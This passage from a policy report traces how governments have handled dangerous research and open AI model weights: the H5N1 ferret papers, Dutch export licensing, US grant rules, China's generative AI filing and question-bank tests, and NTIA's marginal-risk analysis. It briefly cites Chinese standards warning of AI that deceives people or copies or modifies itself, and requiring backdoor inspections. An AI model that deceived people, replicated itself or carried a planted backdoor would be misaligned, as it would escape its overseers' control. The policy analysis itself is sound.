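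The rule is easy to follow, and it makes the government decide before there are results to leak. Its weakness is that an official reading a grant proposal may not foresee a dangerous result. The exception for statutes also allows restrictions under other laws, such as those on exports. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued at the time that the directive and its covering memorandum contained a loophole for the administration.

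### The editors' statement and the 1918 virus

In practice, the rule left biologists free to publish almost everything. Two papers made some of them uneasy about this. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed even some vaccinated mice. The next year an American team reported building poliovirus from its published genetic sequence.

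In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals published a joint statement on security. They accepted that an editor might sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, and that the journal should then change the paper or reject it. The statement left the decision with editors and was not binding. A rejected author could still go to another journal or post the paper online.

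The following year a National Research Council report recommended that experts review "experiments of concern", and the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The board advises the government on dual-use biology but cannot forbid anything. In September 2005 it reviewed two manuscripts on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. One team had worked out the last parts of the virus's genetic sequence from preserved tissue, and the other, at the government's own Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had used the sequence to rebuild the live virus. The board concluded that the journals should publish the research openly, and they did that October.

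### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed about 59 percent of those with recorded infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research.

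Fouchier's team had combined genetic engineering with repeated infection of ferrets. Their paper showed that as few as five mutations could be enough, according to *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had reached a similar result by changing the protein the virus uses to attach to cells. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

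The papers were already with *Science* and *Nature* when the government asked the NSABB for advice. The board found the results important because they showed that H5N1 had the potential to cause a pandemic. It also feared that a government, group or individual could use the methods to make such a virus. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

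On 20 December 2011 the health department passed the advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding request. The official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) describe no legal threat. The editors would consider cutting the papers only if flu researchers and health officials with a legitimate need could still see the full versions. The government began work on a way to share them securely, but when the board met again in March 2012, officials told it that they had not found one.

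The board wanted to restrict access to the H5N1 methods, much as Meta later tried to do with LLaMA. The influenza case was harder in one respect, because the people with the best claim to the details worked in many countries. Laboratories depend on virus samples from the places where bird flu circulates. In 2011, after years of negotiation, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed that countries would share samples and receive some of the benefits of the research. That December, the WHO warned that the new studies could undermine this agreement.

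On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that made highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and on work with the strains they had already made. American agencies that conducted or funded such research promised to observe the pause too. The scientists later extended it to about a year. The field was small, with 36 signatories according to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), and much of its money came from agencies that had joined the pause. Similar conditions made the voluntary review of cryptography papers work for a time. The pause covered new experiments but did not cover the two manuscripts.

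### Why the board changed its mind

On 29 and 30 March 2012 the NSABB reviewed revised versions of both papers, heard from the authors, considered new data on the spread of the virus in nature, and received a classified security briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific revision.

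The members disagreed about how dangerous Fouchier's mutated virus was. His team had clarified that the virus spread through the air but killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. The majority concluded that the paper did not show how to make a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne. The six dissenters thought the mutated virus appeared as dangerous as its natural parent, which was known to be highly lethal in people, and that the paper could immediately help anyone who wanted to misuse it. They worried less about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

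The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that knowledge of the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in birds and other animals and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, so attention to the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that mattered for their health.

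In its later report, the board conceded that such decisions "ultimately depend upon informed but subjective judgments". It proposed four signs that an H5N1 study might need something other than ordinary publication: the work produces a more dangerous virus, the harm could come soon, drugs and vaccines against it are inadequate, and misuse would require little further information and only readily accessible skills and materials. A study could need special treatment without meeting all four. The last sign is also a reasonable test for a model release, since the extra skill and equipment a user needs largely determine who can do harm with the weights.

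The board wanted officials to identify dangerous work early in the research, before "a manuscript is ready for publication". By March 2012 Fouchier had described his results at a public conference and reviewers had read the papers. Refusing to publish could still have protected the details, but researchers in the field already knew that the experiment was possible and roughly how it had gone.

### The Dutch export licence

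Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper, but no law let them ban a publication. They did have Regulation 428/2009, the European Union's export-control law for dual-use items, which requires a licence to send listed goods, or the technology for making them, out of the EU. The list includes highly pathogenic avian influenza virus. On 7 March 2012 the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that Fouchier would need a permit to send the detailed findings outside the EU (CIDRAP, *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, 2012). This covered his submission to *Science*, an American journal. No European government had demanded an export permit for a scientific manuscript before.

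Fouchier told reporters, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the maximum penalty at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. In an April 2012 debate in the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2012), a Socialist member called on the government to lift its "publication ban". Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for trade, replied that there was no ban, only a document that needed an export licence. For a scientist whose journal was in Washington, refusal of a licence would have had much the same effect as a ban.

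Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. Bleker's letter to parliament, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cited the NSABB's favourable advice and the American government's decision to follow it, but mentioned no separate Dutch assessment of the risk. The only government that claimed a legal power over the paper therefore used it to adopt a foreign advisory board's conclusion. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, with some of the gap due to revisions the board had requested.

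Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. It argued that the EU regulation's exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain both applied, because Fouchier had used well-known methods to find out how the virus could adapt to mammals. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. It held that the work went beyond basic research because making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal". It also held that courts should read exemptions narrowly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

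In the summer of 2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that judgment. It reasoned that Erasmus had asked for a licence and received one, so it had nothing to complain about and the lower court should not have taken the case. The ruling left unsettled whether the work was basic research and whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. The government considered its approach vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that most people thought the 2011 rules still applied. He added that a scientist who wanted to challenge them should go to court before applying for a licence.

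The dispute exposed several practical problems with using export law to control publication. The regulation relies on a list of pathogens, and Fouchier pointed out that the list omitted H7N9, another bird flu, even though it had killed 43 people in China in 2013. He also estimated that hundreds of papers a year dealt with listed pathogens and would need permits if officials applied the rule consistently. Van der Bruggen thought that an author who published in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, although people around the world could read the article within minutes. Nobody had a workable way to apply the rule to conference talks, and Fouchier had announced his results at a conference before any official asked for a licence.

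The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent expert commission that scientists could consult throughout a project. In October 2014 the Dutch government declined, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy objected that both offices were part of the government and that dual-use research raised questions beyond exports. States can still use export controls to contain biological knowledge, and China has proposed a ban on exporting some pathogen technology.

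### American control through grants

Unlike the Dutch, American officials put conditions on research money. On 29 March 2012, the day the NSABB began its second review, the government published a policy requiring agencies to examine the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax and bird flu. That October the White House halted new funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger ability, if they could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

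The pause lasted until December 2017. From then on, the health department reviewed proposals that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic before funding them. In May 2024 the White House merged the rules for dual-use and pandemic research into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. OSTP published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

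The earlier policies mostly worked from lists of pathogens. The new one applies to any biological agent and asks what an experiment would do to it. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
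- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Fouchier's experiment would almost certainly fall under this ban, and so would the 1918 reconstruction that the NSABB cleared in 2005.

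Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposed work could produce any of these outcomes. If it might, they and a committee at their institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent the banned result. An independent federal panel then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no such risk. A scientist whose project unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. Grant recipients must confirm that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay them, which helps the government sue for false claims if they lie.

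None of this forbids scientists to publish, and whether American law would allow such a ban is a separate question about prior restraint. The policy only suggests that journals consider closer review of papers on potentially dangerous work. According to a summary from ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, the policy is not meant to stop anyone from publishing basic or applied research. Under the grant conditions, however, a plan to reduce risk may require the researcher to warn a journal before submitting a paper and to limit how information is shared, and a scientist who breaks the plan risks losing the grant. That is hard to reconcile with Directive 189, which directed the government either to classify fundamental research or to leave its reporting unrestricted.

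People who favour strict oversight have criticised the policy, as have people who do not. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes it will discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to the feature, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment.

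The stopped projects show how vague wording can delay research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps them on hold until agencies publish detailed guidance and set up the review panel. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the panel and until mid-November to issue the guidance.

### What the grant rules miss

Federal funding gives the US government strong influence over universities, because few biology departments could do without it. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must look for dangerous research in all its laboratories, including privately funded work, and report it to its main federal funder every year. But the policy does not ban the privately funded work. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though refusal may count against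 them if they apply for grants later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

The main American law with real penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold listed pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that no broader federal biosafety law has enforceable penalties. The programme covers H5N1, so a private company could not legally repeat Fouchier's work without registering. But it governs the organisms themselves, so a laboratory could work on an unlisted agent without breaking its rules.

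The US government has less control over foreign laboratories. It had influence over Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam because NIH had funded his work, but it has much less over laboratories it does not fund. The 2026 policy forbids federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" and requires oversight to American standards elsewhere. This keeps American money out of risky foreign projects but does not end them, and it gives foreign scientists one less reason to answer American questions. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, NIH asked the Wuhan Institute of Virology for laboratory records from work it had helped to fund, and did not get them. The health department could only bar the institute from future funding.

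Governments can restrain a university biologist more easily than a company that wants to release model weights. The biologist needs grants, a secure laboratory and a local committee's approval, and each gives officials a chance to intervene before there is anything to publish. An AI developer with private investors needs none of these from the state, so a grant condition would apply to academic models, and perhaps to companies that want government contracts, but not to a privately financed release.

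### Biological models and their training data

Some AI models are built for biology. They learn from protein or genetic sequences, much as a language model learns from text, and can predict what a sequence does or propose new ones. Their developers usually publish the weights. The models are much smaller than the leading language models, so they are cheaper to train, copy and modify.

No government appears to require a licence to release a biological AI model or the pathogen data behind it. The American policy of July 2026 explicitly excludes purely computational research, including developing models and software and using them to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology (Nextgov, *White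 House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The 2024 policy went slightly further by encouraging institutions to oversee computational work that might directly enable the design of dangerous pathogens.

This distinction between designing and making has some logic, because a sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody with the skill and equipment turns it into a living organism. But the distinction helps only if the rules cover the laboratory doing that work. If a developer in the United States publishes a model that can design a dangerous agent, anybody can download it, including people in countries where American grant conditions do not apply.

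Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the companies have considerable discretion over how they do this, and that their evaluations are hard to compare. These duties probably do not cover models trained only on proteins, which are hardly general-purpose, and most of which are far too small to meet the compute threshold for systemic risk.

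Some states do restrict biological data, but to protect personal data and national advantage. Since 2025 the United States has limited bulk transfers of Americans' genetic data to China and several other countries, and China regulates the export of its citizens' genetic material and information. These rules do not stop anyone from publishing the pathogen sequences from which a model would learn about viruses.

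Researchers have proposed controls on those sequences. More than 100 scientists at a 2025 meeting in Asilomar, California, endorsed limits on data to prevent the misuse of AI for biological weapons, and one group has since designed a scheme with five levels of protection. In testimony to a House committee, Pannu (2025), a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, asked Congress to have OSTP draw up a framework for controlling biological data. Pannu also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to have authority to define the small group of biological models that endanger society. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report from August 2026, has a 15-page appendix on legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

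In the meantime the choice belongs to developers, who can filter their training data before they publish. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, examined this method on protein models. Filtering reduced the targeted abilities and left others largely intact, but fine-tuning could sometimes restore the targeted abilities. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason their weights are safe to release.

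## China's filing rules for algorithms and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

Even a privately funded AI company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and receive a filing number before opening it to the Chinese public. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and under Chinese law it is a lighter procedure than a licence. For generative AI, however, officials test the model and can reject the filing.

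The CAC built this system mainly to control what people in China read online. It affects the release of model weights only indirectly.

### Recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis

The filing system began with recommendation algorithms. The CAC and three other departments issued provisions on them at the end of 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The provisions cover software that personalises feeds, ranks items, filters search results, assigns gig work or generates content. Much of the text protects consumers. According to an overview by the law firm Han Kun (2026), an app must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use their buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

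Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" have to file, which in practice seems to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. The provider has ten working days from launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a description for publication. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number or reject the filing with reasons, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners. Because the service was already running by then, the system served as a register and did little to hold back releases. By January 2023 it contained 223 algorithms, mostly from well-known websites and apps, according to Han Kun (2023).

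The deep-synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. They cover software that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, and they extended the duty to file to "technical supporters", meaning organisations that supply the technology behind somebody else's service. Han Kun (2023) concluded that both the companies supplying the underlying models and the companies whose apps use them have to file. No other part of the filing system applies as directly to model developers. The CAC published its first list of filed deep-synthesis algorithms in June 2023, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2023).

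### The Interim Measures of 2023

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. The draft applied to anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. It allowed regulators to fine companies and order them to stop offering generative AI.

The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), was milder. The CAC and six other departments issued it in July, and it took effect on 15 August. The accounting firm PwC noted that the departments had removed the fines and the orders to stop from the draft. Regulators now penalise companies under older laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials issue a warning or an order to correct the problem, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses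 or the case is serious.

The departments also narrowed the scope. Article 2 applies the Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there. In its commentary on the final text, Han Kun welcomed the exemption as a great relief for companies that are still developing a model or that use generative AI only in their own offices.

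MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says in *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* that the CAC probably relaxed the rules to help domestic companies during the contest with the United States. If so, foreign competition led the regulator to give up some of the control over Chinese firms that it had proposed no more than three months earlier.

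Article 17, the core of the filing system, requires a service that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 provisions. Under Article 19, officials can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and give them technical help during an inspection. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies use "technical measures" to block foreign services that break the rules.

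### One company's application

A Chinese company that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own language model faces two filing procedures, one for the algorithm and another for the generative AI service. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".

A guide from Guangzhou's city government sets out both. For the algorithm, the company registers on a CAC website and waits for its company details to be approved. It then uploads a signed commitment, an account of who is responsible for safety, a self-assessment and a draft public description of how the algorithm works.

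The filing for the model itself is much heavier. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC and assembles:

- a description of the service, the training data and the content moderation;
- a safety assessment report;
- the user agreement and privacy policy;
- the rules its staff followed when labelling data;
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions;
- details of its programming interface, and test accounts with and without the extra moderation.

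The company can assess itself or hire someone else to do it. Under the 2024 technical standard, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment sign the report. If the company fails a requirement, it can argue that another measure achieves the same result, or explain how it plans to comply.

Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are dissatisfied, they tell the company what to change, and it revises the paperwork or adjusts what the model can do and resubmits. If they approve, they pass the file to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again. A company that passes gets a filing number, which it must display to users. One that fails at the national stage has to start the filing again, and the guide describes no appeal.

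The Interim Measures set no deadline for testing the model. According to an anonymous page on ToolNavs, a directory of AI tools, the process generally takes three to six months, but this is weak evidence. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a shorter local registration and does not need to submit a safety assessment.

The CAC had 64 generative AI services on file at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in *China Daily*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The latest figures, from the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, show 1,245 services filed and another 955 apps and functions registered by 31 October. That is 497 new filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The notices list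 approvals but do not give the number of refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often the regulator turns a company away.

### The question banks

The detailed tests come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) on 29 February 2024 to support filings under the Interim Measures. A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed, and took effect on 1 November 2025. It has the same numbers for the main tests:

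| Test | Questions the company must prepare | Questions drawn for a test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | refuses at most 5% |

The company writes the questions and must update them at least once a month. The last test prevents a company from making its model refuse everything sensitive. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 15 of 300. A model that gives the wrong answers would also fail.

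Companies must also test their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96 percent of those must be clean.

### Political content and dangerous abilities

Both standards list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", which include inciting subversion, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Another nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and bad answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A company needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the rest, which adds up to

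(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 850 + 280 = 1,130

questions. Core values and discrimination make up 850 of these, or about three-quarters. The company can distribute the other 870 of its 2,000 questions as it likes.

None of the 31 risks is about hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control over an AI system. A company could put a question about nerve gas under terrorism or harm to health, but the standards don't require one. Zou and Zhang, two legal and communication scholars, say the Interim Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. Özcan and colleagues say that, for advanced AI, the Measures put less emphasis on testing for unexpected behaviour.

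The 2024 standard told providers, in one sentence, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It gave no test to go with that sentence, which is missing from the 2025 standard. The 2025 standard added a duty to inspect models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in a model and can trigger later.

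These tests measure how often a model gives a bad answer, not what it can do, so adding more questions about weapons would not solve the problem. A 90 percent pass mark may be reasonable for insults or copyright, but it would be useless for a model that could help somebody make a dangerous virus, since one helpful answer might be enough.

Companies that publish weights helped write these tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.AI, helped draft the 2024 one. The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the 2025 national standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but officials use it when they assess filings. Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked on the standard's English translation, doubted that officials could enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely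 and replace their models so quickly.

### Where model weights fall

A developer that posts weights on an American platform such as Hugging Face, for people abroad to download, is largely outside the Interim Measures. The file it offers produces nothing until somebody runs it, and the people downloading it are not the public in mainland China. If the developer has no public service in China, the exemption for research and development also covers it. The Measures do not require a company to obtain a filing number or tell the CAC before it publishes weights.

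It is less clear whether the rules cover downloads inside China. The Measures define a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to provide a service, through programming interfaces "and other means". A regulator could argue that a free download on a Chinese website is one of those means. The duty on technical supporters might also apply to a developer whose model runs inside other companies' Chinese apps, but that developer would only have to file the algorithm.

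The rules can still apply to weights stored on a customer's device. Under the 2025 standard, the maker of a model that runs on phones or other devices has to activate the service through official channels, include a module that checks the output against keywords and keeps logs, and push updates whenever the device is online. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 ran on phones, and 第一财经 (2026), a business news outlet, carried a report that Apple had completed a filing for Apple Intelligence on tablets and laptops. The standard's duties only work when the maker keeps some control over the software, and a developer that publishes raw weights does not keep that control.

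Many developers both publish model weights and run a filed public service. DeepSeek publishes its weights, and its service was on the CAC's list by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The filing covers what DeepSeek offers the Chinese public, but the same model can circulate abroad without a filing.

The domestic tests can still affect the weights that people download abroad. Both standards test the model's direct output, before any filtering, so the company has a strong reason to train the required political behaviour into the model itself. If it then publishes that version, users in other countries get the same behaviour. They can remove it by fine-tuning, but casual users probably won't.

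Filing also influences which open models Chinese companies use. The 2024 standard required anyone building a public service on another company's foundation model to choose one already on file. The 2025 standard does not repeat the rule, but only apps that call a filed model qualify for the shorter registration. A company that prefers an unfiled foreign model would have to complete the full filing procedure for it. The CAC can thus keep a model's weights out of most lawful public services in China, whoever published them, but this does not protect people in other countries.

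### Guidance and legislation since 2024

China's documents on more extreme risks are mostly guidance. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The Framework warns that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that humans could lose control of it. It also warns that flaws in a foundation model spread to the products other companies build on it, which applies particularly to open weights. Yet the 2024 version encouraged developers to open-source their technology to make China's supply chains more secure. The official report *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (王, 郝 and colleagues, 2025) lists the Framework and the Interim Measures among the state's main AI policies, but the Framework is voluntary and gives officials no power to stop a release.

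China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 2026. A new article commits the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not mention open-source models or create a procedure for approving them. The amendment gives regulators a firmer legal basis for creating such a procedure later.

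The main addition in 2026 was a set of measures on AI companions and other services that imitate human personalities. The CAC's December 2025 draft of these measures again applied only to services for the public in mainland China. Companies filed one such service in September and October 2026.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government institute, acknowledged in January that defences were still at an exploratory stage, that testing had become harder, and that traditional forms of management were difficult to adapt to AI.

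### Filing as informal leverage

Filing may still give officials some power over weights. A developer with a Chinese chatbot depends on the regulator for as long as the chatbot runs, because officials can inspect it, suspend it for serious violations, or delay the developer's next filing. If the company files a service before it publishes the weights, officials will also have tested the model before anyone can download it. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse a private request to withhold the weights, and the public would probably never hear about the request.

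Graham Webster, who writes on Chinese technology policy, thinks in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". But in 2026 DeepSeek openly released V4, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, all leading models. Webster infers that officials did not regard the spread of those models as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source as well as security and controllability. Webster takes this as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance them.

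Officials may have the power to block these releases but have allowed them because they saw more benefit than danger in open models. The releases also do not show that this power comes from filing. A laboratory that earns most of its money abroad could publish first and accept trouble with its Chinese app, although other agencies could still reach its staff and offices. Filing probably does give officials leverage over a company like DeepSeek, which has a large public service at home.

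To stop a dangerous release, the CAC would also need to learn of the danger before the developer uploaded the weights. The filing tests could detect unwelcome answers about Chinese history, but not a model's ability to break into a power company's network, so the warning would have to come from somebody else.

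## The first American debate over restricting weights, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden tried to get that kind of warning from American developers themselves. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences the line was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A company had to describe its training plans, state who held the weights and how it protected them, and hand over the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second had to report too. Running flat out, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

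10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about twelve days.

Biden based the order on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. When Biden signed it, nobody outside the companies knew of a model above the threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized the proposal.

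On open weights, Biden only asked for advice, telling the Commerce Department to consult the public about "dual-use foundation models" whose weights anyone could download, and to recommend what to do about them. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

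### The options before NTIA

The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, which received 332 public comments. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

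NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the field and preparing to step in, or leaving developers alone and perhaps encouraging openness. It set out the arguments in a chapter, also online, titled *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

The government could ban publication of the weights, control their export, license each firm that receives them, or require a staged release, in which the developer widens access gradually and watches for harm at each stage. Supporters argued that restrictions would make biological weapons harder to build and keep rival states from basing their own models on the weights for free. Opponents replied that outsiders would find it harder to examine advanced models, and that investment and talent might move to more permissive countries. NTIA added that if other capable countries did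 not restrict their developers, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". A rule built on the order's definition would also not cover models well below 10 billion parameters, which people already use to make sexual images of children.

Leaving developers alone would burden them least, and active support for openness could help universities and small firms. But under either policy, the government would know little about a dangerous model if one appeared and would have few ways to respond. Monitoring would avoid that, though it would cost taxpayers some money and burden the companies that had to disclose information.

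### The test of marginal risk

To choose between these policies, NTIA asked how much risk open weights add to what exists without them. It counted a risk (or a benefit) as "marginal" only if it met three conditions:

1. It is greater for a dual-use foundation model with open weights than for a similar model with closed weights.
2. It is greater for such models than for smaller AI models and for other technology, such as search engines.
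3. It goes beyond the risk from weights that people can already download.

Releasing a model that gives a novice useful advice on growing a dangerous virus adds marginal risk only if the novice could not get the same advice from a web search, from an earlier open model, or by tricking a closed model. In July 2024, NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, helped people make biological weapons more than the internet did.

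The test is useful because it stops a government from banning a model for giving information that is already in a library. But the third condition works badly when models improve gradually. Each release may be only slightly more dangerous than the one before it and so pass, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. NTIA warned that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another, but the test measures only the danger added by the latest release.

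NTIA also admitted that evidence justifying a restriction might come only after the weights were public, because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released.

### Monitor now, restrict later

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to keep the option of restricting certain classes of model. The agency thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be.

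In the meantime it wanted the government to be able to detect danger and respond. Officials would collect evidence by encouraging standards, paying for research and, where appropriate, compelling developers to accept audits and disclose information. They would agree in advance on warning signs and thresholds, and hire enough technical, legal and policy experts to interpret what they found. If the evidence crossed a threshold, they could restrict access to models or take some other measure.

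Much of this depended on the lag between closed and open models. NTIA expected the abilities of leading closed models to appear in open ones "within months or years", so closed models could serve as an early warning. If testers found that a closed model could plan a serious cyber attack, there would be roughly that long to act before somebody published an open model that could do the same. A 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

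### The control on closed weights

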